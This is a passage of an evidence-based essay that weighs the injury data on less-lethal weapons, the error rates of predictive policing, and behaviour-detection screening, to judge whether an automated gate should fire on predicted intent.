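The type of ammunition also limits how well the review's findings apply to a device at a gate. Many of the studies came from Israel and the Palestinian territories and concerned rubber-coated metal bullets. Munitions that contained metal, including bean bags full of lead pellets, caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. Newer rounds with a hollow or soft tip may do less damage, though Haar and colleagues warn that all these projectiles can fly unpredictably.

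Hospital reports from recent protests also leave out how many rounds police fired. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one trauma centre within 48 hours, a large number for one hospital, during the protests that followed the death of George Floyd. In Switzerland, where police use scattershot that releases several rubber pieces at once, *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* describes a long and growing series of eye injuries. It warns that underreporting may lead police to use such weapons for longer and more freely.

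Eight of the studies in the Haar review either linked injury severity to firing distance or noted that police had fired from closer than the weapon's stated range. Firing from farther away reduces both the force of the blow and the accuracy, and several studies described rounds that hit bystanders or peaceful demonstrators instead of the intended target. A correct decision to fire could therefore still hurt people nearby, as with the heat beam.

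### Electroshock weapons

*Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons used by law enforcement* (Bozeman et al., 2009) covers every use of an electroshock weapon, such as a Taser, against suspects by six American police agencies over three years. Physicians reviewed the police and medical records of all 1,201 people. Only three (0.25%) had a significant injury. Two had brain injuries from falls, and the third had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Everyone else had mild injuries or none, and most of the mild injuries were small punctures from the weapon's barbs.

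Journalists' counts are far more alarming. *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations* (Reuters) reports that 1,081 people died after police shocked them with a Taser, up to the end of 2018. *Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them* (Dunklin, Foley and colleagues, Associated Press, 2024) reports that 1,036 people died between 2012 and 2021 after police used force that is not supposed to kill. This count includes people whom officers hit or held face down without using a weapon. The two totals overlap, so they cannot be added together.

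The medical study and the death counts can all be accurate, because even a small risk causes many deaths if police use the weapon often enough. If a Taser killed one person in 5,000, a million uses would cause 200 deaths, but a study of 1,201 uses would probably record none. Even when a study of that size finds no deaths from the weapon, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 400. Nobody can calculate the real risk from the Reuters total, because the United States has no national record of how often police use Tasers.

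The medical study and Reuters also counted deaths differently. Two of the 1,201 people in the medical study died in police custody, but medical examiners found that the weapon had neither caused nor contributed to either death. Reuters listed deaths that followed a shock, whatever the official cause, so it would probably have included both.

When Reuters (2017) published its method, it had counted 1,005 deaths after Taser shocks, not all of them necessarily caused by the shock. Its reporters had obtained official rulings on the cause of 712 of these deaths. Coroners and medical examiners had named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of those, often alongside heart disease, drugs or other injuries. The manufacturer attributed only 24 deaths to its stun guns, all from secondary injuries such as those from falls and fires.

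Official rulings can also understate the role of force. Taylor Ware, a 24-year-old former Marine in a manic episode, died after an officer's dog bit him, police shocked him and held him face down, and a medic injected him with a sedative. A coroner called the death natural and blamed "excited delirium", a diagnosis that major medical groups reject. Dunklin and colleagues found that medical officials linked about half of the 1,036 deaths to police force, but blamed many others on drugs or existing illness without mentioning significant force.

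A study of ordinary arrests may include few of the people most at risk. Half of the people in the Bozeman study were 30 or younger, and 94% were men. The Taser's maker, now called Axon, warns police that its weapons pose a higher risk to pregnant women, young children, frail or old people, people with heart conditions and people on drugs. According to Reuters' *Why 'Higher Risk' Human Targets Get Shocked With Tasers*, these groups make up nearly a third of Americans but more than half of the 1,028 deaths that the agency had found by then. This suggests that vulnerable people face more danger but doesn't prove it, because police also use Tasers disproportionately on people who are drunk or high. The systematic review *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* found no proof that the weapons directly harm vulnerable groups or that they are safe for them.

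The injury rate from the medical study gives a rough lower estimate of the harm the imagined gate would do. If the gate shocked its thousand or so harmless people, two or three would have a significant injury, though the study's margin of error allows for about one to seven. Most of the rest would have puncture wounds and a few seconds of severe pain. Women, children and old people make up a larger share of the people who walk past a gate than of the people police usually shock, so the true figure could well be higher.

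In one death covered by the Associated Press investigation, police misread a man's behaviour, a mistake that a behaviour detector could also make. On a freezing night in 2015, police in Albany, New York, saw Donald Ivy leaning as he walked, with only one hand in his coat pocket, and thought he might have a gun or drugs. He was unarmed, had been to a cash machine to check on a disability payment, and had paranoid schizophrenia. He cooperated at first, but officers thought his answers were deceptive, and by their account he began to resist when one of them touched him. An officer fired a Taser and Ivy ran. The officers caught him, beat him with batons, shocked him again and held him face down until he stopped breathing.

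His walk was only part of why the officers fired. Their suspicion led them to stop him, his reaction to the stop seemed to confirm it, and each use of force then gave them a reason for the next. A machine that fires first and treats flight or confusion as hostility could repeat these steps much faster.

### Chemical irritants

Haar and several of the same colleagues did a similar review of tear gas and pepper spray. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) covers 31 studies from 11 countries that reported injuries to 5,131 people. Two people died. The review's abstract and its breakdown by type put the number with permanent disabilities at 58, though another passage puts it at 67. Of the 9,261 injuries, about three-quarters were minor, such as streaming eyes or a sore throat, and 8.7% were severe.

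These figures look much milder than those for projectiles, and irritants are probably safer on average, but the reviews cannot be compared directly. Nearly 3,700 of the 5,131 people came from one study of pepper spray cases reported to an American poison control system. Many people call poison control about symptoms that do not need surgery, whereas several of the projectile studies drew their cases from operating theatres or mortuaries. The irritant studies also did not report how many people were exposed, so the risk per use cannot be calculated from them.

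The most serious harm often came from the container or the surroundings. Canisters and other projectiles that carry the chemical caused 231 injuries, 27% of them severe. They blinded people, caused three people to lose a limb and left one in a persistent vegetative state. Two people died. One suffered a head injury from such a projectile in Nepal, and the other, a man in Bahrain, stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas inside his home. None of the studies attributed a death to pepper spray.

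Enclosed spaces increased the dose of irritant, and crowds added the danger of stampedes, which the review's totals exclude. Haar and colleagues cite reports of stampedes after police used irritants, including ones that killed at least 20 people at a stadium in Egypt in 2015 and 43 people in South Africa in 2001. A gate can funnel people into a narrow space, so a device that released gas there could cause a crush even if the gas itself did little harm.

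Gas also spreads to people nobody aimed at. The patients in the review ranged from three months to 94 years old, partly because some studies concerned accidents. Police may also use the gas again before people have recovered. Some nights of the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, had more than 20 uses of chemical munitions, according to *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults who reported exposure*. An automated device that responded to each new alarm could expose people to a similar total dose without anyone deciding that it was acceptable.

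### Whether these weapons replace guns or add force

People usually defend less-lethal weapons by arguing that the alternative is worse. Studies that compare injuries across kinds of force offer some support for this. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) pooled field studies from the United States, Britain and Canada. The table gives the average share of people injured, weighted by the number of incidents in each study.

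| Kind of force | Injured, all studies | Injured, higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Electroshock | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

Most of these injuries were minor, so an injury rate of about a quarter for electroshock is consistent with the 0.25% rate of significant injuries in the Bozeman study. Rates also varied widely between studies. For electroshock, they ranged from 0% to 75.6%, partly because some researchers counted the barb wounds and others did not. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen et al.) found a similar ranking in 2,348 incidents at 17 American agencies. Chemical agents carried the lowest risk of hospital treatment or death, and police dogs caused the most injuries.

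Other researchers compared agencies with and without electroshock weapons, or the same agencies before and after adopting them. Nielsen and colleagues list several such comparisons. In a study of 24,380 incidents by MacDonald and colleagues, the risk of injury to suspects fell to between 47% and 70% of its earlier level. Taylor and Woods found injury risks that were 22% and 56% of those at agencies without the weapons. But Lee and colleagues found that sudden deaths in custody became 6.4 times as frequent after agencies introduced Tasers. Such deaths are rare, so they can rise steeply while injuries in general fall.

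Injury rates per incident do not account for any change in how often police use force. Suppose police injure 40 people in 100 uses of force. If Tasers cut the injury rate to 25% but lead officers to use force 160 times, police would still injure 40 people and would use force on 60 more people than before.

Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers in Chicago's police department could carry Tasers. The department then gave them to patrol officers too. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, used this change to estimate the effects of Tasers. Taser use rose sharply, but at first officers seldom used Tasers in place of other force. After the department retrained them, they did so more often, replacing both milder and harsher force. Fewer officers were injured, but neither the rate nor the total number of civilian injuries changed.

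Ba and Grogger also found no evidence that officers fired their guns less. They reached the same result in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), an event study of the same policy. Police shootings are rare, so a study of one city could miss a small decrease. Some officers have surely used a Taser where they would otherwise have fired a gun. But if Tasers had mainly replaced guns, the large rise in Taser use should have come with a visible drop in shootings.

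In a randomised trial in the City of London, Barak Ariel and colleagues compared shifts on which some officers carried Tasers with shifts on which none did. They found that officers used force more often on the Taser shifts. Random assignment makes it less likely that those shifts were simply more dangerous.

Comparing less-lethal weapons with guns makes the least sense for a device that fires on predicted intent, because a guard without the device would let most of the people it hits walk past.

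### What automation would change

Software could refuse to fire a projectile at someone's head or at anyone too close, just as it could block a dangerous power setting on the heat beam. Better aim could greatly reduce lasting harm, since eye injuries usually end in blindness and limb injuries rarely cause lasting disability. But software cannot steer a rubber round that veers off course, and a person who ducks at the sound of a launcher may be hit in the face by a round aimed at the legs. Haar and colleagues also note that nobody has properly validated the "safe" firing distances, so a machine could keep to the required distance every time and still cause severe injuries.

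A machine could also time each shock and cut off the current at a set limit. Michael Mears, a disabled veteran with an enlarged heart, died in Los Angeles after an officer shocked him six times for a total of 53 seconds, including one shock that lasted 32 seconds. The officer testified that he thought each shock lasted five seconds and did not know that the current flowed for as long as he held the trigger.

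However, there is a reason to make an unattended device shock people for longer. A Taser gives officers a few seconds to take hold of someone, but at a remote gate there may be no officer nearby. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025) observe in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* that use at greater distances, for example from drones, may require prolonged exposure. The Congressional Research Service lists drones with Tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets among the weapons in development. The designer of an automated gate would have to choose between a short shock, after which an attacker could get up, and a long one, for which the police injury data are a poor guide. Axon tells officers in its guidelines to avoid repeated or prolonged shocks, and notes that safety tests typically involved no more than 15 seconds of exposure.

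Officers and cameras cannot see many of the conditions that put a person at higher risk. "People don't walk around with signs," said James Ginger, a former policeman who monitors police departments for the courts. Reuters calculated that nearly 80% of Americans could belong to a higher-risk group, because any woman of childbearing age might be pregnant and any man might have a weak heart. A machine that avoided everyone who might be vulnerable would therefore rarely fire.

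Officers have also ignored dangers that were plain to see. Reuters' *US Communities Rethinking Taser Use After Deaths* describes how an officer in Cincinnati used a Taser in 2018 on an 11-year-old girl who ran from him after shoplifting. In Lima, Ohio, Brittany Osberry shouted that she was pregnant before an officer pressed a Taser into her abdomen. In Montana, Stanley Downen, who was 77 and had advanced Alzheimer's disease, threatened officers with rocks outside a veterans' home. An officer shocked him, and he fell head first onto the pavement and died three weeks later. Human judgement failed in all three cases, so removing it would not necessarily be a loss. A well-designed automated system might at least avoid firing at anyone of a child's height.

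A police officer can notice things that a machine was not programmed to detect. The officer can hear a woman say that she is pregnant, see that a man is standing at the top of some steps, or recognise a confused patient from the care home next door. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* places responsibility for safe use on a well-trained police officer. If an automated device has no such officer, its designers have to anticipate each of these hazards.

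Seven of the projectile studies found that delays in medical care made injuries worse. A guard can give first aid immediately, such as rolling an unconscious person onto their side so that they can breathe, rinsing pepper spray from their eyes or pressing on a wound. An unattended gate can call an ambulance but can't give first aid while the person waits for it.

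## How often predictive policing is wrong

The number of harmless people an automated weapon would injure depends on how often its forecasts are wrong and on what each shot does. Nobody has published an error rate for a gate that fires on predicted intent. But police departments have used software to forecast crime for more than a decade, and outsiders have checked some of the results.

Some predictive policing software forecasts places and some forecasts people. A place forecast names an area and a period, such as one city block during the night shift. A person forecast gives a named individual a risk score or puts them on a list. The file that rates the man at the gate as dangerous is a person forecast. A gate could also use a place forecast, for example by firing more readily on nights when the software predicts trouble nearby.

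### Geolitica in Plainfield, New Jersey

The best-known place forecasts came from an American company called PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method. They divided each police district into boxes 150 metres across and estimated the rate of crime in each box with a formula adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

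λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time t, and μ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past year's crimes. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Every day the software ranks the boxes and marks the highest-ranked ones on a map for officers to patrol. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so it has no information about who is in a box.

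The Markup's 2023 article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compares these forecasts with events in Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, and describes the method in detail. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have scared the criminal off. The journalists therefore needed to know where officers had gone, and of the 38 police departments they had been investigating, only Plainfield's supplied enough records. Its officers had hardly used the software, so the test was unusually free of this problem.

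The journalists started with all 23,760 predictions that Geolitica made for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. Each prediction specified a box roughly 500 feet (150 metres) across, a shift of a little over 11 hours and a category of crime. They removed 129 predictions because an officer had been in the box during the shift, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if the city's crime reports included a crime of the predicted category inside the box during the shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged every box to 600 feet, which favoured the software.

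| Category of crime | Predictions made | Correct, leaving out patrolled boxes | Reported crimes the software anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,766 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All categories | 23,760 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

Geolitica did worse than the illustrative detector at the gate, which was right in about 0.9% of its alarms. Much of the failure came from the rarity of the crimes. Each day, Plainfield recorded about one crime of the kinds Geolitica forecast, and the software marked 80 boxes. Even if each of the 336 crimes had fallen in a separate marked box, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes anticipated is a fairer measure of skill, but at 10% it is also unimpressive. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

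Plainfield is one small city, and the software may have done better elsewhere. Geolitica warned the police in Elgin, Illinois, that it might not work well in places with little crime. The test also covers only reported crimes. According to a 2019 federal report that the journalists cite, only 41% of violent crime victims told the police. If the unreported robberies and assaults fell inside the boxes as often as the reported ones, the true success rate for those crimes would be higher than 0.6% but still under 2%.

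On the company's website, a retired Plainfield sergeant praised the software because a robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted spot. The department's captain told the journalists that he did not know of the incident. It may well have happened, since 80 predictions a day for ten months will produce some striking matches.

### Why a weak forecast can still direct a patrol

Mohler and colleagues tested the method in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, with better results. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift. The researchers measured the accuracy of each set on days when officers had not received that set. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries and vehicle crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Boxes chosen at random would have contained about 1%. In Maidstone, a district of Kent,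 the software's boxes covered about a thousandth of the land and contained 9.8% of the crimes it was forecasting.

The software predicted where crime would happen better than a professional did, but most of the boxes it marked on the map had no crime. In Southwest Division, it marked roughly 4,700 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes occurred in them, or about one for every hundred boxes.

In three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw each day determined whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's. The officers did not know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrolling the boxes on the software's map reduced crime by 7.4%, or about four crimes per division per week. They found no statistically significant reduction from patrolling the analyst's boxes.

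The 7.4% figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and nobody assigned that time at random. The trial randomized the choice between the software and the analyst, and the difference between their estimated effects is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence that the software forecasts better than an analyst, but weaker evidence that it prevents more crime. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisors.

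Independent evaluations have been less encouraging. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview by the American think tank R Street Institute, describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which a model the police department had built produced no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2024 review of place forecasting screened 161 studies and found only six that met its highest standard of evidence. The R Street overview is more favourable to risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as vacant buildings and bus stops. Crime fell in several cities after officials used it to decide where to act, which could mean adding a street light or building on an empty lot.

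Even a success rate of 1% may be good enough for a patrol. Officers have to be somewhere when they are not answering calls, and in the Los Angeles trial they stayed in a box for 20 minutes on average, so the city loses little if nothing happens there. Mohler and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 minutes (17 hours) of patrol in the software's boxes prevented one crime, and many police chiefs would consider that worthwhile. Most visits to a box where no crime occurs injure nobody, but sometimes the harm is greater. "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there," the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup.

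A weapon cannot use a place forecast this way, because the forecast does not identify anyone. Suppose 300 people pass through a Plainfield box during a shift, and one of them will commit the predicted robbery if it happens. At a success rate of 0.6%, the chance that any particular passer-by is the robber is 1 in 50,000. Even if the forecast were certain to be right, the chance would be only 1 in 300. The weapon would need another way to identify the robber, and if that worked, the forecast would add little.

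### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013 Chicago's police department gave its district commanders the first Strategic Subjects List, which newspapers called the "heat list". It named 426 people whom a model had placed at high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model from police records of who had been arrested together. It estimated a person's risk of being killed from two counts: how many homicide victims had been arrested with that person, and how many had been arrested with one of that person's fellow arrestees.

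The list began as a forecast of victims, but the police treated the people on it as "persons of interest". *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) opens with the case of one of them, Robert McDaniel. He was 22 and had no record of violence when a police commander arrived unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The department had refused to choose people for the list at random, so the evaluators compared listed people with similar people who had been left off. Headquarters had left off some people with high scores, partly at its own discretion and partly because most districts received only about their top 20 names. The evaluators started with 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim, and gave the most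 weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and risk score. They followed both groups for a year.

Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. People on the list were in real danger, since 0.7% of them were killed, 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. But more than 99% of the city's victims were not on the list, and 423 of the 426 people on it were not killed that year.

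The list did not protect the people on it, who were about as likely to be shot or killed as people in the comparison group. The city's homicides had begun to fall months before the list came out, and they continued to fall afterward. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations by commanders at the department's management meetings, and in more than two-thirds nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

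People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as similar people to be arrested for a shooting. The numbers are small, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group, and the difference may not mean that the model had identified future shooters. Police told the evaluators that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so the forecast may have helped to produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it. Even if all nine were guilty, about 98% of the people on the list were not arrested for a shooting that year.

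The developers improved the model. According to their figures, quoted by Saunders and colleagues, 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Risk was highly concentrated in this group, which is a good reason to offer those people help. However, the 29% includes victims as well as shooters, and the other 71% were not involved in gun violence during that period.

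The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a risk score from the department in July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if the arrest was for speeding or the courts had cleared them. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some of its records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. One commander believed that about 95% of those with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for 16.3%. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

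An automated gate that relied on this file in December 2018 would have used scores more than two years old. It might also have fired at a man because he was likely to be the victim of a shooting.

Forecasts about people can do some good if the response is mild. R Street Institute points to focused deterrence, in which police warn people at high risk of violence and offer them social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes reduced violence. But Saunders and colleagues note that police and community workers had chosen the people for these programmes without a predictive model. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to identify likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. In 2024 the office paid $105,000 to four residents, admitted that it had violated people's constitutional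 rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

### A year's risk and the next five seconds

A risk score covers a long period, but a prediction that triggers a weapon at a gate has to be right about the next few seconds. Eighteen months contain about 9.5 million five-second periods. If we use the best figure from Chicago and assume, unfairly, that all of the 29% were shooters and that each fired on one occasion, equally likely to be at any time, the chance that a person from the top of the list would shoot someone in a given five seconds is about 1 in 33 million.

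Some moments are much more dangerous than others, but even if one were a thousand times as dangerous as the average, the chance of violence would still be only 1 in 33,000. The score can't identify such a moment, because it is the same whether the man is asleep or reaching for a gun. Only what he is doing at the time distinguishes the two situations.

A defender of risk scores could answer that no sensible designer would fire on the score alone. The gate would use the score as a starting point and then take the man's behavior into account. By Bayes' rule, this could make a large difference. If a high score multiplied the odds of an attack at this gate by 100, the odds before any alarm would rise from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999. An alarm from the illustrative detector would then bring the probability of an attack to about 49%, compared with 0.9% for a stranger.

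But Chicago's data do not provide evidence for the multiplier of 100. The scores there measured the risk of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim, anywhere in the city. A man with a dangerous rival across town may be no more likely than anyone else to attack a guard. A person's history with police may also raise both the score and the chance of an alarm. The people on Chicago's first list had an average of 19 earlier arrests and 41 "contact cards", which record other encounters with police. A man with that history might hurry past a uniformed guard for reasons unrelated to an attack, and the software would then count his past twice. Even if the multiplier were correct, about half of the people the gate fired at would be harmless.

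Some criminologists argue that a forecaster should accept many false positives, because missing a future killer is far worse than flagging a harmless person. Saunders and colleagues discuss this argument and add that false positives matter little if the response to a flag is cheap and harmless, but can become "a huge problem" if it is invasive or harmful. A visit from a social worker does little harm, but an electric shock hurts the person who receives it and gives them no chance to explain first.

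### How police records distort the next forecast

Errors in a forecast can also perpetuate themselves, because police record more crime where they spend more time. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols concentrated on district A, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in district B. The department has ten patrols, and each finds one crime a week wherever it goes. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, six go to A and four to B. After ten weeks the totals are 120 and 80. District A still appears to have 60% of the crime, and the department cannot tell from its records that the districts are the same. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, the totals after ten weeks are 160 and 40, and A appears to have 80%.

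Lum and Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California. To measure crime without relying on police data, they estimated drug use from a national health survey and census data. Drug use seemed to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly poor and non-white areas as elsewhere. Using the police records, PredPol's published algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The researchers then simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With each round of new data, the algorithm's forecasts became more concentrated on the places it had already chosen.

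PredPol objected that it avoided forecasting drug crime because police enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check, and that the same problem would arise with any records that cover some neighbourhoods more fully than others. The objection and the reply are both fair. The strength of the effect for burglary or car theft depends on how much of the data comes from victims who call the police and how much from officers on patrol.

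*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn of red and black balls, where each ball is a recorded crime in one of two areas. The colour of the ball drawn each day decides which area the officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes that area more likely to come up again. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the second area. With figures from the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded drug crime, the model ended up sending all patrols to one of them, although it had 56.7% of the two areas' combined crime.

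Reports from residents weaken the effect considerably. If officers' discoveries and residents' reports carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area a share of about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This supports PredPol's decision to concentrate on crimes that victims usually report. But the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally faithfully, which Ensign and colleagues consider a generous assumption.

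As a remedy, they propose that if police spend 90% of their time in one area, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In their simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates. It works because somebody knows where the patrols went, and because a patrol that finds nothing provides evidence that the forecast was wrong.

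An automated weapon might not leave such evidence, because its log looks the same whether it drove off an attacker or a harmless man. If the operator recorded a harmless man as a repelled threat and retrained the software on the log, the weapon would become more likely to fire at people like him. There would be no equivalent of a resident's phone call to correct the mistake, unless somebody found the man and learned why he had come.

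### Forecasts in use in 2025 and 2026

Police have bought fewer stand-alone forecasting products in recent years. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking took over Geolitica's customers and hired its engineers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the forecasting code. The European Union now bans some forecasts that profile individuals. But according to the R Street Institute, prediction has since moved into broader police software that combines cameras, face recognition and other data, which makes it harder for outsiders to test separately.

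Prisons and probation services still commonly forecast how individuals will behave. In England and Wales, staff use a system called OASys to score the reoffending risk of more than 1,300 people a day, according to *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch. OASys has been in use since 2001, and the government planned to replace it in 2026. Prisoners complained that they could not get false information about themselves corrected.

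The same ministry has studied whether it can forecast murder. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes a project that combined the ministry's data with police records. The ministry called it a study of which offender characteristics increase the risk of homicide, as Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025) reports, and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Such a study harms nobody directly, but the Chicago results suggest that its findings would be hard to use, because even in a group with 233 times the ordinary risk of being killed, almost nobody was killed.

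Michigan's prison service planned to start testing a new system on 1 December 2026 that updates prisoners' security classifications with live data. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated this. The value of a 30% improvement depends on how accurate the old system was. If 10 of every 100 prisoners it flagged went on to be violent, the improvement could mean 13 of every 100, with 87 still wrongly flagged. Saunders and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model that finds six killers per 100,000 people instead of one has improved by 500%. A classification seriously affects a prisoner's life, including how freely he can move and which courses he can take, but officials can review it later.

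In the United States, some forecasts already lead armed officers to stop people. A 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, describes Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers nobody suspects of a specific crime. An officer can at least talk to the driver and let them go.

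Some of the strongest supporters of crime forecasting would not let a forecast trigger force automatically. Gilad (2026), in *The next policing revolution is preventing crime before it happens*, wants AI to combine data from police, hospitals, schools and city services, but writes that a warning "must not produce automatic police action" or mark anyone as a future offender. In Gilad's example, assaults are rising in a nightlife district. The software might find that they peak when the bars close and the buses have stopped, and the city could respond with later buses, better lighting and some extra police.

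## Reading intent from behaviour

Forecasting what the man at the gate will do in the next few seconds requires watching him, because a risk score cannot show when he is about to act. The US government has tried this with trained observers at airports and with sensors that measure the body from a distance. Computer scientists also train software to anticipate people's actions from video. None of the systems described here controlled a weapon, but they come closest to making the judgement required for a gate to fire on predicted intent.

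### SPOT at American airports

In 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes their procedure. Officers worked in pairs, watching the security queue and chatting briefly with people in it. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception that stood out from normal behaviour at that checkpoint. TSA thought an officer could assess an average passenger in under 30 seconds.

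If a passenger reached a set number of points, the officers searched him and his bags and drew him into casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If he showed enough further signs to pass a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

TSA kept the score sheet confidential until The Intercept (2015) published its contents. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms each added one point. A rigid posture or a "cold penetrating stare" added two, and appearing to be in disguise added three. TSA also deducted points, so a passenger who fidgeted, sweated and stood rigidly would score four, but only two if he and his apparent wife were both over 55. The deductions crudely accounted for base rates, since TSA considered such couples less likely to be terrorists.

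TSA told The Intercept that no single behaviour would lead to extra screening. That is a weak safeguard if one cause, such as a fear of flying, produces several signs at once. A former manager in the programme said "virtually every passenger" would show more than one behaviour on the sheet.

GAO counted the results in 2010 and again in 2013.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
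|---|---|---|
| Passengers searched and questioned | 151,943 | About 61,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | About 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of those searched | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Even these small percentages overstate how often SPOT detected what it was meant to detect. In the earlier period, the most common grounds for arrest were immigration status (427 people), outstanding warrants (209) and forged documents (166). Officials did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

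GAO also traced the travels of people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots, and found that at least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. This is weak evidence against SPOT, because nobody could confirm that behaviour officers were at those checkpoints at the time, and the officers stopped only about one passenger in 13,000. Some of the travellers were on their way to training or fighting abroad and had no known plan to attack the flight, so they may have had little to be nervous about.

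Most of SPOT's mistakes did little harm because a person looked again before anything worse happened, but some were more serious. *Airport security*, Weinberger's 2010 feature in Nature, describes how behaviour officers in Philadelphia singled out Nicholas George, a 22-year-old student. In his bag, screeners found flash cards for his Arabic studies and a book they considered critical of American foreign policy. Police handcuffed him and held him for four hours before releasing him without charge. An automated gate that fired at SPOT's first threshold would have hit George before anyone opened his bag. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, it would have hit about 61,000 people at the 49 airports in the table.

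### What the auditors found

TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by the time of the 2013 audit. GAO looked for scientific support in four reviews covering more than 400 studies from 60 years of research. On average, people who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One review found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it. Another found that liars tend to move their hands, feet and legs less than usual, although most people believe the opposite. Officers who give points for fidgeting may therefore flag the wrong passengers.

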